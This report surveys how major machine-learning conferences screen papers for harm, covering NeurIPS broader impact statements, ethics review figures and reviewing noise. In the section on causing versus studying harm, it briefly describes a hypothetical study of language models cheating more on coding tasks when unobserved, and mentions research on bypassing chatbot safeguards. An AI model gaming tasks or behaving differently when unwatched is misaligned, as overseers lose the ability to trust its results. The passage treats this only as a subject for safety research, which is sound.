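# AI risk research and ethics review at the major machine-learning conferences

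## How machine-learning conferences choose papers and where harm is considered

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. It produced the language models behind today's chatbots. Its researchers publish most of their work at a few yearly conferences, mainly NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Since 2020 the organisers have tried several ways of getting authors and reviewers to consider the harm a paper might do.

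The same people also choose which studies of AI risk to accept. This is separate from screening papers for harm, and a rule that requires screening does not by itself make a paper about AI risk more likely to be accepted.

### Conferences, journals and workshops

In machine learning the conference paper is the main publication, while in most sciences a conference talk is a preview of the journal article. Reviewers read the full paper, the accepted version enters the conference's permanent proceedings, and employers treat it as finished work. Speed is probably a large part of the reason. A journal takes papers at any time and may send them back for revision more than once, whereas NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September.

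The field still has journals, and conferences feature some of their papers to help them reach an audience. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 articles from three journals a place at its December meeting for "increased visibility".

AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers all of AI, including older branches such as planning and logic. The Association for Computational Linguistics runs the ACL family of conferences on language, which includes ACL, EMNLP and NAACL.

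Conferences also host workshops, which are short meetings on a narrow subject. Each workshop's organisers choose its papers, if it takes any. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. A paper in the main proceedings is archival, meaning that it is the version of record and its authors cannot publish it again elsewhere. Most workshop papers are non-archival, and both NeurIPS and ICML let authors submit the same work to the main conference later. "Presented at NeurIPS" can therefore refer to a main-conference paper or a workshop paper, and anyone who counts safety papers has to say which kind they are counting.

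The main track, where most technical papers are submitted, carries most of the prestige. The NeurIPS main track received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026) have published similar totals.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
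| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.52% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

These percentages make selection look a little harsher than it is. ICLR's denominator includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers removed for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, about 39% were accepted.

### One paper's way to a decision

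Suppose a hypothetical team has built a method that copies anyone's voice from five seconds of recording, and wants to submit a paper on it to NeurIPS in 2026. The team reads the call for papers, which lists 21 topics, and chooses a track. There is a main track, one for evaluations and datasets, and one for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new technical results. Nobody can move the paper to another track afterwards. The call is the first point at which harm can be considered, because its topics give authors some idea of what the organisers want.

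The submission has nine pages, without the authors' names, plus a paper checklist of questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook requires the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts, so the team may discuss voice fraud in the introduction, the conclusion or an appendix. ICML instead requires an impact statement at the end of every paper, and supplies a stock sentence for authors who see nothing in particular to report.

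Software then matches the paper to reviewers, partly using the reviewers' bids. Authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Each reviewer scores quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and the paper as a whole from 1 to 6. Harm already counts at this stage, since NeurIPS lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the possible grounds for the lowest overall score. It also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about the possible bad effects of their work. That seems wise, because otherwise authors would be safest not mentioning those effects.

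A reviewer who suspects a serious problem but wants an expert's opinion can flag the paper for ethics review, a second review by people chosen for their expertise in ethics or harms. The review form lists eight kinds of major concern, and the voice copier most obviously fits "deception and harassment". When the problem is clear, NeurIPS asks the reviewer to skip the ethics review and raise the problem directly with the area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees a group of papers and recommends decisions on them.

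Ethics reviewers are volunteers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. NeurIPS (2025) had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers. The ethics reviewers' comments go to the authors, the other reviewers and the area chair, but ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. The ACL family of conferences has a similar step. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, whoever flags a paper must justify the flag.

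In a 2026 pilot, the area chair then writes a first assessment so that the authors know which objections matter before they reply. The authors respond, the reviewers discuss the paper, and the area chair agrees on a recommendation with a senior area chair, who keeps standards consistent across several area chairs. The program chairs, who are the top organisers, make the final decision.

Area chairs strongly influence which papers are accepted. The NeurIPS organisers told them in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgement "largely determines our program". The 2025 program chairs describe accepting papers that area chairs had defended against the reviewers, and rejecting some highly rated ones after an area chair found a serious fault. ICML wants its area chairs to know several major sub-areas of machine learning because they have to judge how important a paper is, which they can't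 do by adding up its scores.

Harm can also affect the final decision. In extreme cases, the program chairs of NeurIPS or ICML may reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific merit. Otherwise, the area chair weighs the ethics reviewers' comments as one factor among others.

Other conferences use different review processes. AAAI, for example, reviews papers in two phases. For its January 2026 meeting, it sent out the first rejections on 15 September 2025, about three weeks before authors could answer their reviewers, so papers rejected in the first phase were turned down without an author response.

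### Causing harm and studying harm

The voice copier is research that may cause harm, while a second invented paper studies harm. It tests whether language models cheat more on programming tasks when they have reason to think that nobody is checking, and its results would be hard to use for fraud.

The AI risk paper goes through the same process. The checklist questions on societal impact take a few minutes to answer. No reviewer flags the paper, so no ethics reviewer sees it. Acceptance depends on whether the reviewers find its question significant and its experiments sound, and if they think the risk is far-fetched, none of the provisions on harm will help. Under those provisions, the voice-copying paper might receive lower scores, gain a paragraph on safeguards, or in principle be rejected. A conference could therefore make its harm rules much stricter, and change the voice-copying paper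 considerably, without changing the share of papers on AI risk.

Some papers can help both to prevent harm and to cause it. Publishing a new way to bypass a chatbot's safeguards shows developers a weakness they can repair, but also teaches the method to every reader. A rule against harm can therefore hinder research on harm, because a reviewer may well flag such a paper under "safety and security". NeurIPS makes some allowance for this work. It asks authors who expose a security hole to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner, which is much milder than asking them not to publish. It also bars the use of datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits and critical assessment.

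In this report, AI safety research means work on preventing serious harm from capable AI systems, including misaligned behaviour (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and dangerous misuse. The cheating study counts as safety research, and so does the chatbot trick if the aim is defence. The voice copier does not, although a tool for detecting copied voices might.

The boundary between AI safety and neighboring fields is unclear. Robustness research studies whether a model still works when its input is strange or hostile, so a chatbot whose safeguards fail under clever questioning has both a robustness problem and a safety problem. Privacy research overlaps with safety when a capable model leaks personal data from its training or helps somebody track a person down. Fairness research studies whether a system treats some groups worse than others. This is a societal harm, but even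 a simple credit-scoring formula with no advanced capabilities can discriminate, so much fairness work falls outside AI safety as defined above. Many researchers would draw the line elsewhere.

The conferences' topic headings don't show how many papers are about safety, and estimates of the yearly share depend heavily on who is counting. ICML puts safety under "trustworthy machine learning", along with fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability and a few other topics. The NeurIPS call lists 21 topics, and none mentions safety, fairness, privacy or robustness by name. The closest is probably "socio-technical aspects of AI". Both lists are explicitly open-ended, so papers on unlisted subjects are still eligible.

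### How much luck there is in a decision

Reviewers may reject a safety paper because they dislike its subject. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and the 2025 program chairs concede that even experienced reviewers can struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. But one rejection is very weak evidence that this happened, because so much of any decision is luck.

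The best measurement of that luck comes from an experiment by the four program chairs of NeurIPS 2021, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked 10% of submissions at random and sent two copies of each to separate committees, each with its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees did not know which papers had been duplicated. They disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out.

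The committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random with probability *p* = 0.227, they would have disagreed on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, or 35.1%. The actual rate of disagreement, 23%, is about a third lower. This may slightly overstate the committees' consistency, because the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

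Authors tend to remember that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, so rerunning the process would replace about half of the accepted list. Rejections were more stable, since a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. The committees also agreed poorly on which papers to flag for ethics review.

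The conference's growth does not seem to explain the disagreement. In a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of the size, two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Careless reviewing does not seem to be the main cause either. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. However, the survey covered only about half of the disputed papers, and the people who answered may have been the more diligent ones. The experiment itself was also imperfect, because some authors put real effort only into defending the copy with the better scores.

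A safety paper good enough for half of all committees to accept would still be rejected half the time, even if no reviewer were biased against the subject. The decision alone cannot show whether bias caused a rejection, but the reviews might, if a reviewer dismisses the subject outright.

The reviewers could still be biased. The experiment measures how often the committees disagree, so it can't detect mistakes that both make. Both committees came from the same community, and a dislike shared by that whole community would appear in the data as agreement.

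To show bias against a subject, someone would have to compare many papers on it with many similar papers on other subjects. If the usual acceptance rate is 25% and the true rate for safety papers is 20%, it takes roughly 560 safety submissions to detect the gap reliably (with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power). Even then, the gap might reflect weaker papers. Outsiders mostly lack the data for this comparison because NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors ask, so they can't count the safety papers that were rejected.

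## NeurIPS 2020: a broader impact statement in every paper

Before 2020, machine-learning authors were free to discuss the harm their work might do, but hardly any did. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) read the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Of these, 98 did not mention possible bad effects, one mentioned them without discussing them, and one discussed them.

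The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, then rated how it discussed negative effects on a four-step scale, from no mention to a discussion that deepens the reader's understanding of them. They used a similar scale for how well the paper connected its work to a need in society. For 40% of the papers, two researchers rated each one to check that they were applying the scales consistently. Their agreement was 0.79 for negative effects and 0.60 for societal need, on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

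Authors rarely argued for the social benefits of their work either. In 68% of the papers they named no societal need, in 17% they named one without explaining the connection, in 11% they explained it somewhat, and in 4% they made a rigorous case. They mostly addressed other researchers. Birhane and colleagues found appeals to performance in 96% of the papers and to novelty in 77%.

The sample is unrepresentative. The team chose highly cited papers because other researchers imitate them, and some date from 2008 and 2009, when far fewer products used machine learning. But 98 of the 100 papers didn't mention potential harms, so these choices probably had little effect on the result. The 98 included papers on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images, where harm is easy to foresee.

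### A proposal to use peer review

Two years before the NeurIPS rule, twelve computer scientists proposed that reviewers require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". In *It's Time to Do Something*, a 2018 blog post (archived as Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), they compared computing to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. They invited sympathetic reviewers to start with the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

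The word "reasonable" matters because almost any method could contribute to almost any harm. Hecht and colleagues suggested starting with an author-friendly test: authors would address a harm if it was relevant to their paper and the press had covered it widely. The designer of a new blockchain system, for example, would have to discuss energy use. This test is easy to apply, but it misses harms that the press hasn't yet covered widely.

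Many authors would object that nobody can predict how other people will use a general method. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already make such predictions when they promise benefits, and should treat harms with the same rigour. That argument works well for a grant application full of promises, but it is weaker for the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, about two-thirds of which mentioned no benefit to society. A mathematician who proves that an algorithm converges, and claims no social benefit, isn't being one-sided by leaving out social harm.

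The proposal was mainly about disclosure. If authors and reviewers agreed that a paper would do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues still wanted the conference to publish it. They wanted employers to count a record of such work against the researcher, much as they do with plagiarism. They were stricter about grants, because nobody is entitled to public money for research that hurts the public.

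They foresaw that some authors would paste the same stock text into paper after paper. They discouraged this, but thought even stock text would be better than never considering negative effects.

They also expected the change to strengthen the incentives for research that reduces computing's harms. Any such effect would be indirect, however, because naming an unsolved problem in one paper does little to make reviewers like the next paper that tries to solve it. None of the studies of the 2020 statements tested this prediction.

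Hecht and colleagues wrote their proposal as members of the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists. The ACM later disbanded the academy, and Matthews complained in *Embracing Critical Voices* that the society had given the proposal less prominence than it deserved. NeurIPS took the proposal more seriously and recommended it to its authors as reading in 2020.

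### What NeurIPS asked for

In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2020) required every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The program chairs explained that researchers now had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes.

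A list of answers for authors, also from NeurIPS (2020), gave the details. The section had to appear in both the version for review and the final version, and it did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors could write that a discussion was "not applicable" if the work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. For theoretical work, the organisers supplied a sentence to copy: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." For applied work, they offered sentence openings on benefits, negative consequences and the results of a system failing.

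The exemption for general work was generous. A better training algorithm might qualify because it has so many applications that none stands out, yet its consequences could be wider than those of a tool with one obvious use.

NeurIPS asked each reviewer whether the authors had adequately addressed their work's broader impact, with "yes", "no" and "only partially" as the possible answers (*Reviewer Guidelines*, 2020). In a separate question, reviewers marked whether the paper raised ethical concerns, which the organisers told them to leave out of their rating. A paper marked this way could go to the ethics reviewers NeurIPS introduced that year.

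The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that reviewers and area chairs would assess only technical contributions. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) noted that this conflicted with the call for papers, which warned that the conference might reject a submission on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality.

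The two rules are compatible, since a conference can reject a paper for what the research does while ignoring how badly the authors describe it. Authors still had some reason to be nervous, because a candid paragraph about misuse might lead a reviewer to raise an ethical concern, while a bland one carried little risk. The rules included no comparable reward for candour.

About 9% of submissions lacked the required broader impact statement, according to the chairs' figure cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues. That would be roughly 850 papers.

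### What researchers thought of the requirement

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, of the Montreal company Element AI, asked researchers how they had approached the broader impact statement. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), they circulated an anonymous online survey through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, and analysed the first 50 responses. Of these respondents, 37 (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

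The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 83.8% wrote it without help from outside the group of co-authors. Almost half said writing it was not challenging. More than 75% believed the reviewers had not taken their statements into account at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. Even so, 43.2% were confident or very confident that theirs met the requirement.

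Respondents were divided over whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, with 56% disagreeing and 44% agreeing. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement a burden on overworked researchers. Some supporters valued the thinking more than the text, because writing a statement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples.

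These numbers are not very reliable, because the respondents volunteered, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so, and 37 authors are a tiny fraction of those behind more than 9,000 submissions. Even if the 50 respondents had been a random sample, the 56–44 split would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it can't show which view was more common. Enough respondents believed reviewers ignored the statements that an error of that size wouldn't change the finding that the belief was common, though bias in the sample might. The belief was also sensible, given what the organisers had told everyone about rejection.

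### What authors wrote

The evidence on the statements themselves is much better. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the broader impact section from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and matched each paper to its subject area and its authors' institutions. Their dataset covers only accepted papers, which were about a fifth of submissions.

The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median length was 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had joined it mainly to work on those questions. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

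Ashurst and colleagues counted how many authors declined to write a real statement. They assumed that anything over 60 words was a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter statements. They classed 185 papers (10%) as opting out, including 45 of the 74 whose statements they found ambiguous. Depending on how the ambiguous cases are classed, the share could be anywhere from 7.4% to 11.3%. The 10% figure could also be too low, because an author can easily write more than 60 words without saying anything of substance.

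The differences between fields were large.

| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimization supplied about 17% of the papers and over 40% of the opt-outs, which is roughly what the rules invited. It is more surprising that three-quarters of theorists wrote something when they could have copied one sentence. Within applications, statements averaged 265 words in health papers, 223 in language papers (excluding the GPT-3 paper) and 166 in computer vision papers. The low figure for vision is a little worrying, because surveillance and faked video both depend on computer vision.

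The type of employer mattered less. Authors opted out of writing a statement for 11% of purely academic papers and 7% of purely industrial ones, but the 7% amounts to only eight papers. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States, and 135 in those with Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that differing attitudes to ethics or the difficulty of writing in English might explain the difference in length.

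#### Benefits and harms

Judging by word counts, authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms in each statement, using lists from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Synonyms of "positive" occurred 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. At least one synonym of "positive" appeared in 90% of statements, and at least one of "negative" in 80%. Synonyms of "strength" occurred 1.3 times on average and those of "limitation" 0.6 times.

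This is a crude proxy, as Ashurst and colleagues say themselves. It misses the benefit when an author writes that a method could help doctors, because that wording includes no word on the list. It also counts "we foresee no negative consequences" as a mention of harm, though the sentence names none. The second error matters more here, because Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read their statements instead of counting words, found authors who denied any negative consequences. They found others who left harm out or mentioned it only briefly.

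Still, 80% is far higher than the 2% of papers that mentioned bad effects in the sample of Birhane and colleagues. The two figures come from different kinds of papers and different methods, so the gap doesn't measure the rule's effect precisely. It seems safe to say that the rule got authors to write about harm, but it is harder to establish whether what they wrote was useful.

#### Accidents, misuse and long-term risk

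Nanayakkara and colleagues sampled 300 statements and sorted their contents by theme. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21.3%, privacy in 19.3%, and the environment and interpretability in about 10% each. Misinformation and effects on jobs came up in 6% each. In 20.7% of the statements, authors gave advice on using the work safely.

Accidents are closest to the theme of robustness and reliability, since a system that fails on unusual input may hurt somebody. But robustness is also an ordinary technical goal, so an author could mention it without having injuries in mind. Nanayakkara and colleagues identified misuse as a theme but did not count how often it occurred. The 6% for misinformation covers only one form of misuse.

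Across all 1,898 statements, "safety" occurred 202 times, so at most 10.6% of the statements can have used the word. "Malicious" occurred 113 times, so at most 6.0% can have used it. "Privacy" occurred 403 times. The true shares for "safety" and "malicious" are probably lower, because some authors will have used the words repeatedly. These limits apply only to the words, and an author can describe a fraudster without writing "malicious". "Safety" may also refer to a benefit, as when a method makes cars safer.

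The two studies provide almost no data on long-term risk. Only 10.3% of the statements in the sample of 300 indicated when the consequences might occur, and neither study counted references to the distant future or to catastrophe. Ashurst and colleagues mention authors who considered only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. They published their dataset, so someone could still count how many authors in 2020 worried about losing control of AI systems, though I would guess very few did.

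### The case for and against

Prunkl and colleagues set out the arguments for and against the requirement in February 2021, before anyone had analysed the full set of statements. They hoped it would help people anticipate harms and act on them, make researchers reflect, and show policymakers where researchers agreed. They feared it would produce vague or biased statements, encourage a trivial view of ethics, cause resentment, give false reassurance, mislead people about whose job ethics is, and make the field more polarised. Ashurst, a co-author, then led the study of all 1,898 statements and used it to check some of these hopes and fears.

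The best-supported claim for the requirement is that it prompted authors to reflect. Authors wrote something in 90% of the papers, including most theory papers, and some survey respondents said that the thinking was worthwhile. But an hour or two at the end of a project allows little reflection, and an author who had already thought about these questions would have written the same text.

There is less evidence of foresight. Prunkl and colleagues argued that technical researchers are well placed to see applications and failures early because they know their own methods. That is plausible, and the GPT-3 statement is a good example of an attempt to do so. But most of the common themes were concerns the field already recognised, such as privacy and bias. To show foresight, a study would need to find harms that authors named before others had noticed them and then check whether those harms occurred,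 and none of these studies did that.

The requirement came too late to change most projects, because NeurIPS authors wrote the statement after the work was complete. Prunkl and colleagues compare it with institutional review boards, the committees that must usually approve research on human subjects before it begins. The advice on safe use could help later developers, but the studies don't show whether any of them followed it. The requirement might also lead authors to choose different projects next time, but one year of statements can't show whether it did.

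The results for coordination were slightly better. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statements showed roughly which harms researchers recognised, and 16% of the survey respondents, only about six people, had sought outside help.

The fear of poor statements was largely justified. Prunkl and colleagues had pointed to an earlier British experiment in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, none addressed future effects on society, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The NeurIPS authors did better, but many of their statements were brief and some avoided negative effects altogether. Length is a poor measure of quality, though. The example statement NeurIPS provided had only 191 words, so an author who wrote 169 may have been following it.

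Ashurst and colleagues treat the many very short statements as possible evidence that authors were trivialising ethics. This seems a little unfair. The organisers supplied a sentence saying that there are no consequences, so they could expect authors to use it, and it may well be true of a proof about convergence rates.

The survey confirms that some researchers resented the task but doesn't show how many. Prunkl and colleagues feared that a separate section would make ethics look like an afterthought and suggest that individual technical researchers were the best judges of their own work's effects. The survey is relevant to these fears because most respondents wrote the statement without outside help, and most thought that reviewers ignored it.

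Nobody tested whether the statements falsely reassured readers. Both studies of the texts looked at what authors had written, and the survey asked only researchers about their own experience. Nobody measured polarisation either. Researchers disagreed over framing, but they may well have done so before the requirement existed.

The findings suggest that the rule got authors to write impact statements, but that nobody knows how much it improved research. Poor incentives seem to explain much of the statements' weakness. Authors faced a deadline, had few examples, and knew that the section could not determine whether their paper was accepted. Prunkl and colleagues recommended clearer guidance, prizes for good statements and a real place for them in peer review. The last recommendation has an obvious drawback, because technical reviewers would have to grade discussions of social impact that many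 authors felt unqualified to write.

### Why the 2021 chairs dropped the section

NeurIPS didn't try those remedies on the statement. In March 2021 the new program chairs announced in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors would complete a checklist and no longer need a separate broader impact section. The chairs had taken into account a survey of authors, similar efforts in other fields, conversations with researchers, and the views of participants in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020), a workshop at the previous conference.

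Their main reason was that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and "more flexibility in how they discuss this in their papers". The checklist included the question, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put that discussion wherever it fitted best. NeurIPS (2021) described the change as consolidating the previous year's effort.

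The call for guidance fits what Abuhamad and Rheault heard from their respondents, but it doesn't explain why the section was removed, since the organisers could have kept it and supplied better examples. Flexibility is the stronger reason, because an author whose method might help with surveillance can discuss the problem beside the design choice that causes it, which is more useful than a paragraph after the conclusion. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that researchers' hostility to the requirement also contributed, though they couldn't confirm this from the statements.

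The change also had drawbacks. The discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for the new material, authors could use it for another experiment. The checklist asked only about negative effects, which removed the temptation for authors to advertise their work but gave them no separate space to weigh harm against benefit. And because the discussion could now be anywhere in a paper, researchers could no longer extract and compare labelled sections, as they had with the earlier 1,898.

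Ashurst and colleagues thought that one year, with little warning or guidance, was too short to judge what such statements could achieve. NeurIPS ended the experiment before anyone could see whether authors would get better at writing the statements or, as one survey respondent predicted, start copying them from the previous year's papers.

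## NeurIPS 2020 and 2021: ethics reviewers for flagged papers

NeurIPS dropped the separate broader impact section after one year but kept the ethics review it had introduced at the same time. Ethics review was the stronger measure, because it could lead the program chairs to reject a paper that the technical reviewers liked.

### The 2020 pilot

The 2020 program chairs appointed an ethics adviser and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy, fairness and transparency. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the chairs' account of the results at length.

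Only 13 of the 9,467 submissions received an ethics review. A technical reviewer first had to report a concern, such as data that reinforced unfair bias or a method whose main purpose was to injure people. Under the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, the area chair then had to share that concern. The paper also needed strong technical reviews, presumably because there was little point in consulting an ethicist about a paper that the conference would reject anyway.

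The conference rejected four of the 13 papers and accepted seven conditionally, until the area chair had checked the final version. Some authors had to rewrite their broader impact section to discuss risks and safeguards more clearly, and others had to remove problematic datasets. The chairs did not explain what happened to the other two papers.

NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020, although published accounts conflict on this. According to the chairs, all 13 papers had strong technical reviews, and the four rejections were due to "ethical considerations". The rejections were consistent with the warning in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020). However, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that such rejections became possible only in 2021. The confusion probably comes from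 NeurIPS's separate promise not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section.

It is less clear how much power the ethics reviewers had. Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat in advance that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from them, which would have given them a veto. The chairs later described a joint assessment that included the original reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs. For 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues settled the matter by leaving any rejection to the program chairs, a rule that still applies.

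### The objection to policing research

The four rejections caused a public quarrel in December 2020. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, called them "alarming" on Twitter. According to GeekWire, he asked how anyone could guard against ideological bias in ethics reviews, and since when conferences were "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers".

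In a magazine article soon afterwards, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, Domingos (2020) treated the new rules as an attempt to take decisions back from algorithms that are "mathematically incapable of bias". That premise is weak because, although a formula has no prejudices of its own, a program that learns from past decisions can copy the prejudice in them. Nathan Colaner, who teaches AI ethics at Seattle University, told GeekWire that there was no legitimate debate about whether algorithms are neutral, though he thought it unclear whether human or algorithmic bias was worse.

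People who accept that algorithms can discriminate may still worry that ideology will keep 22 volunteers from judging fairly which papers are too harmful to publish.

Rumman Chowdhury, formerly head of responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that qualitative methods have their own rigour and that ethical assessment "can be generalizable and sustainable". The leaders of Domingos's old department objected to his language and argued that research that could cause harm may still be valuable, but that no researcher is exempt from considering the harm. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, agreed that considering ethics was "absolutely essential" but sympathised with Domingos's complaint about online attacks and intolerance of dissent. The quarrel soon moved on to the conference's name and the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and the question about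 biased reviews went unanswered.

Outsiders could not check whether NeurIPS had assessed ethics rigorously, though Chowdhury may well be right that people can do so. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post on Computational Complexity, could imagine legitimate reasons for the four rejections, such as results that rested on biased data, but he saw a "fine line" between those reasons and rejecting a paper because one dislikes its questions or results. Without seeing the process, he couldn't tell which had happened. NeurIPS acknowledged in 2021 that it had previously had no public guidelines on what counted as ethically relevant.

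Prunkl and colleagues describe several computer-networking conferences that already reserved the right to judge the ethics of papers involving users or their data, although they rarely rejected any. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, considered a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test access to websites. After long debates, its committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the controversy. These conferences mostly considered harm to the people being studied, while NeurIPS also considered how other people might later use a method. Such future uses are much harder to judge, which leaves more room for a reviewer's politics to influence the decision.

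### How the process worked in 2021

NeurIPS answered the complaint about secret criteria by publishing ethics guidelines for 2021. The drafting committee included AI ethics researchers, two legal scholars and two machine-learning researchers. It started from the guidance given to the 2020 ethics reviewers. One part of the guidelines covers effects on society, such as injury, "safety concerns" and environmental damage, and the other covers research practice, including consent and the handling of personal data.

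The organisers also changed the purpose of ethics review, which *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) called "educational, not prohibitive". They recruited 105 ethics reviewers so that everyone who submitted a flagged paper would receive advice, even if the paper had no chance of acceptance.

Any technical reviewer could flag a paper by ticking a box and choosing the kind of expertise it needed. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. (The share reached 4.37% in 2022, according to NeurIPS (2023).) An algorithm then matched each flagged paper with two suitable ethics reviewers and spread the work evenly, so each ethics reviewer had four or five papers.

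Of 264 flagged papers (the retrospective gives both totals), 202 received both ethics reviews, 48 received one and 14 received none. The ethics reviewers could start only after the technical reviewers had finished. Authors therefore learned of the flag while answering the technical reviews, but saw the ethics comments only in the discussion that followed.

The ethics reviewers didn't have to read whole papers, but many found that they couldn't otherwise tell whether the authors had thought about a problem. The checklist was supposed to point them to the relevant passages, but it didn't help enough. Months after the conference stopped requiring a section on negative impacts, Bengio and colleagues conceded that having one makes the reviewers' job easier.

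In most cases the ethics reviewers asked only for more discussion. The conference conditionally accepted eight papers with more serious problems, and eventually accepted all eight. The program chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds, after they and the ethics review chairs concluded that its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

Ethics review led to the rejection of four of 13 papers in 2020 and one of 265 in 2021. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 13 papers all had strong technical reviews, while many of the 265 would have been rejected anyway. A fairer comparison counts only the flagged papers that were otherwise good enough. The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, or about 42, so ethics review blocked roughly one in 43, still a much lower rate than in 2020. Some of the remaining difference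 may come from the 2020 rule that an area chair had to share the concern, which probably removed the milder cases.

These figures leave out the separate track for datasets and benchmarks. Many ethical problems in machine learning concern data, but the organisers at first forgot to include this track in the ethics review and added it partway through. Reviewers then flagged ten of its papers, one of which was rejected partly for ethical reasons.

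### What the reviewers flagged

The review form offered seven areas of concern, and Bengio and colleagues counted the papers flagged under each.

| Area of concern | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers with this expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 34 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 24 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 92 |
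| Responsible research practice | 30 | 45 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 13 |
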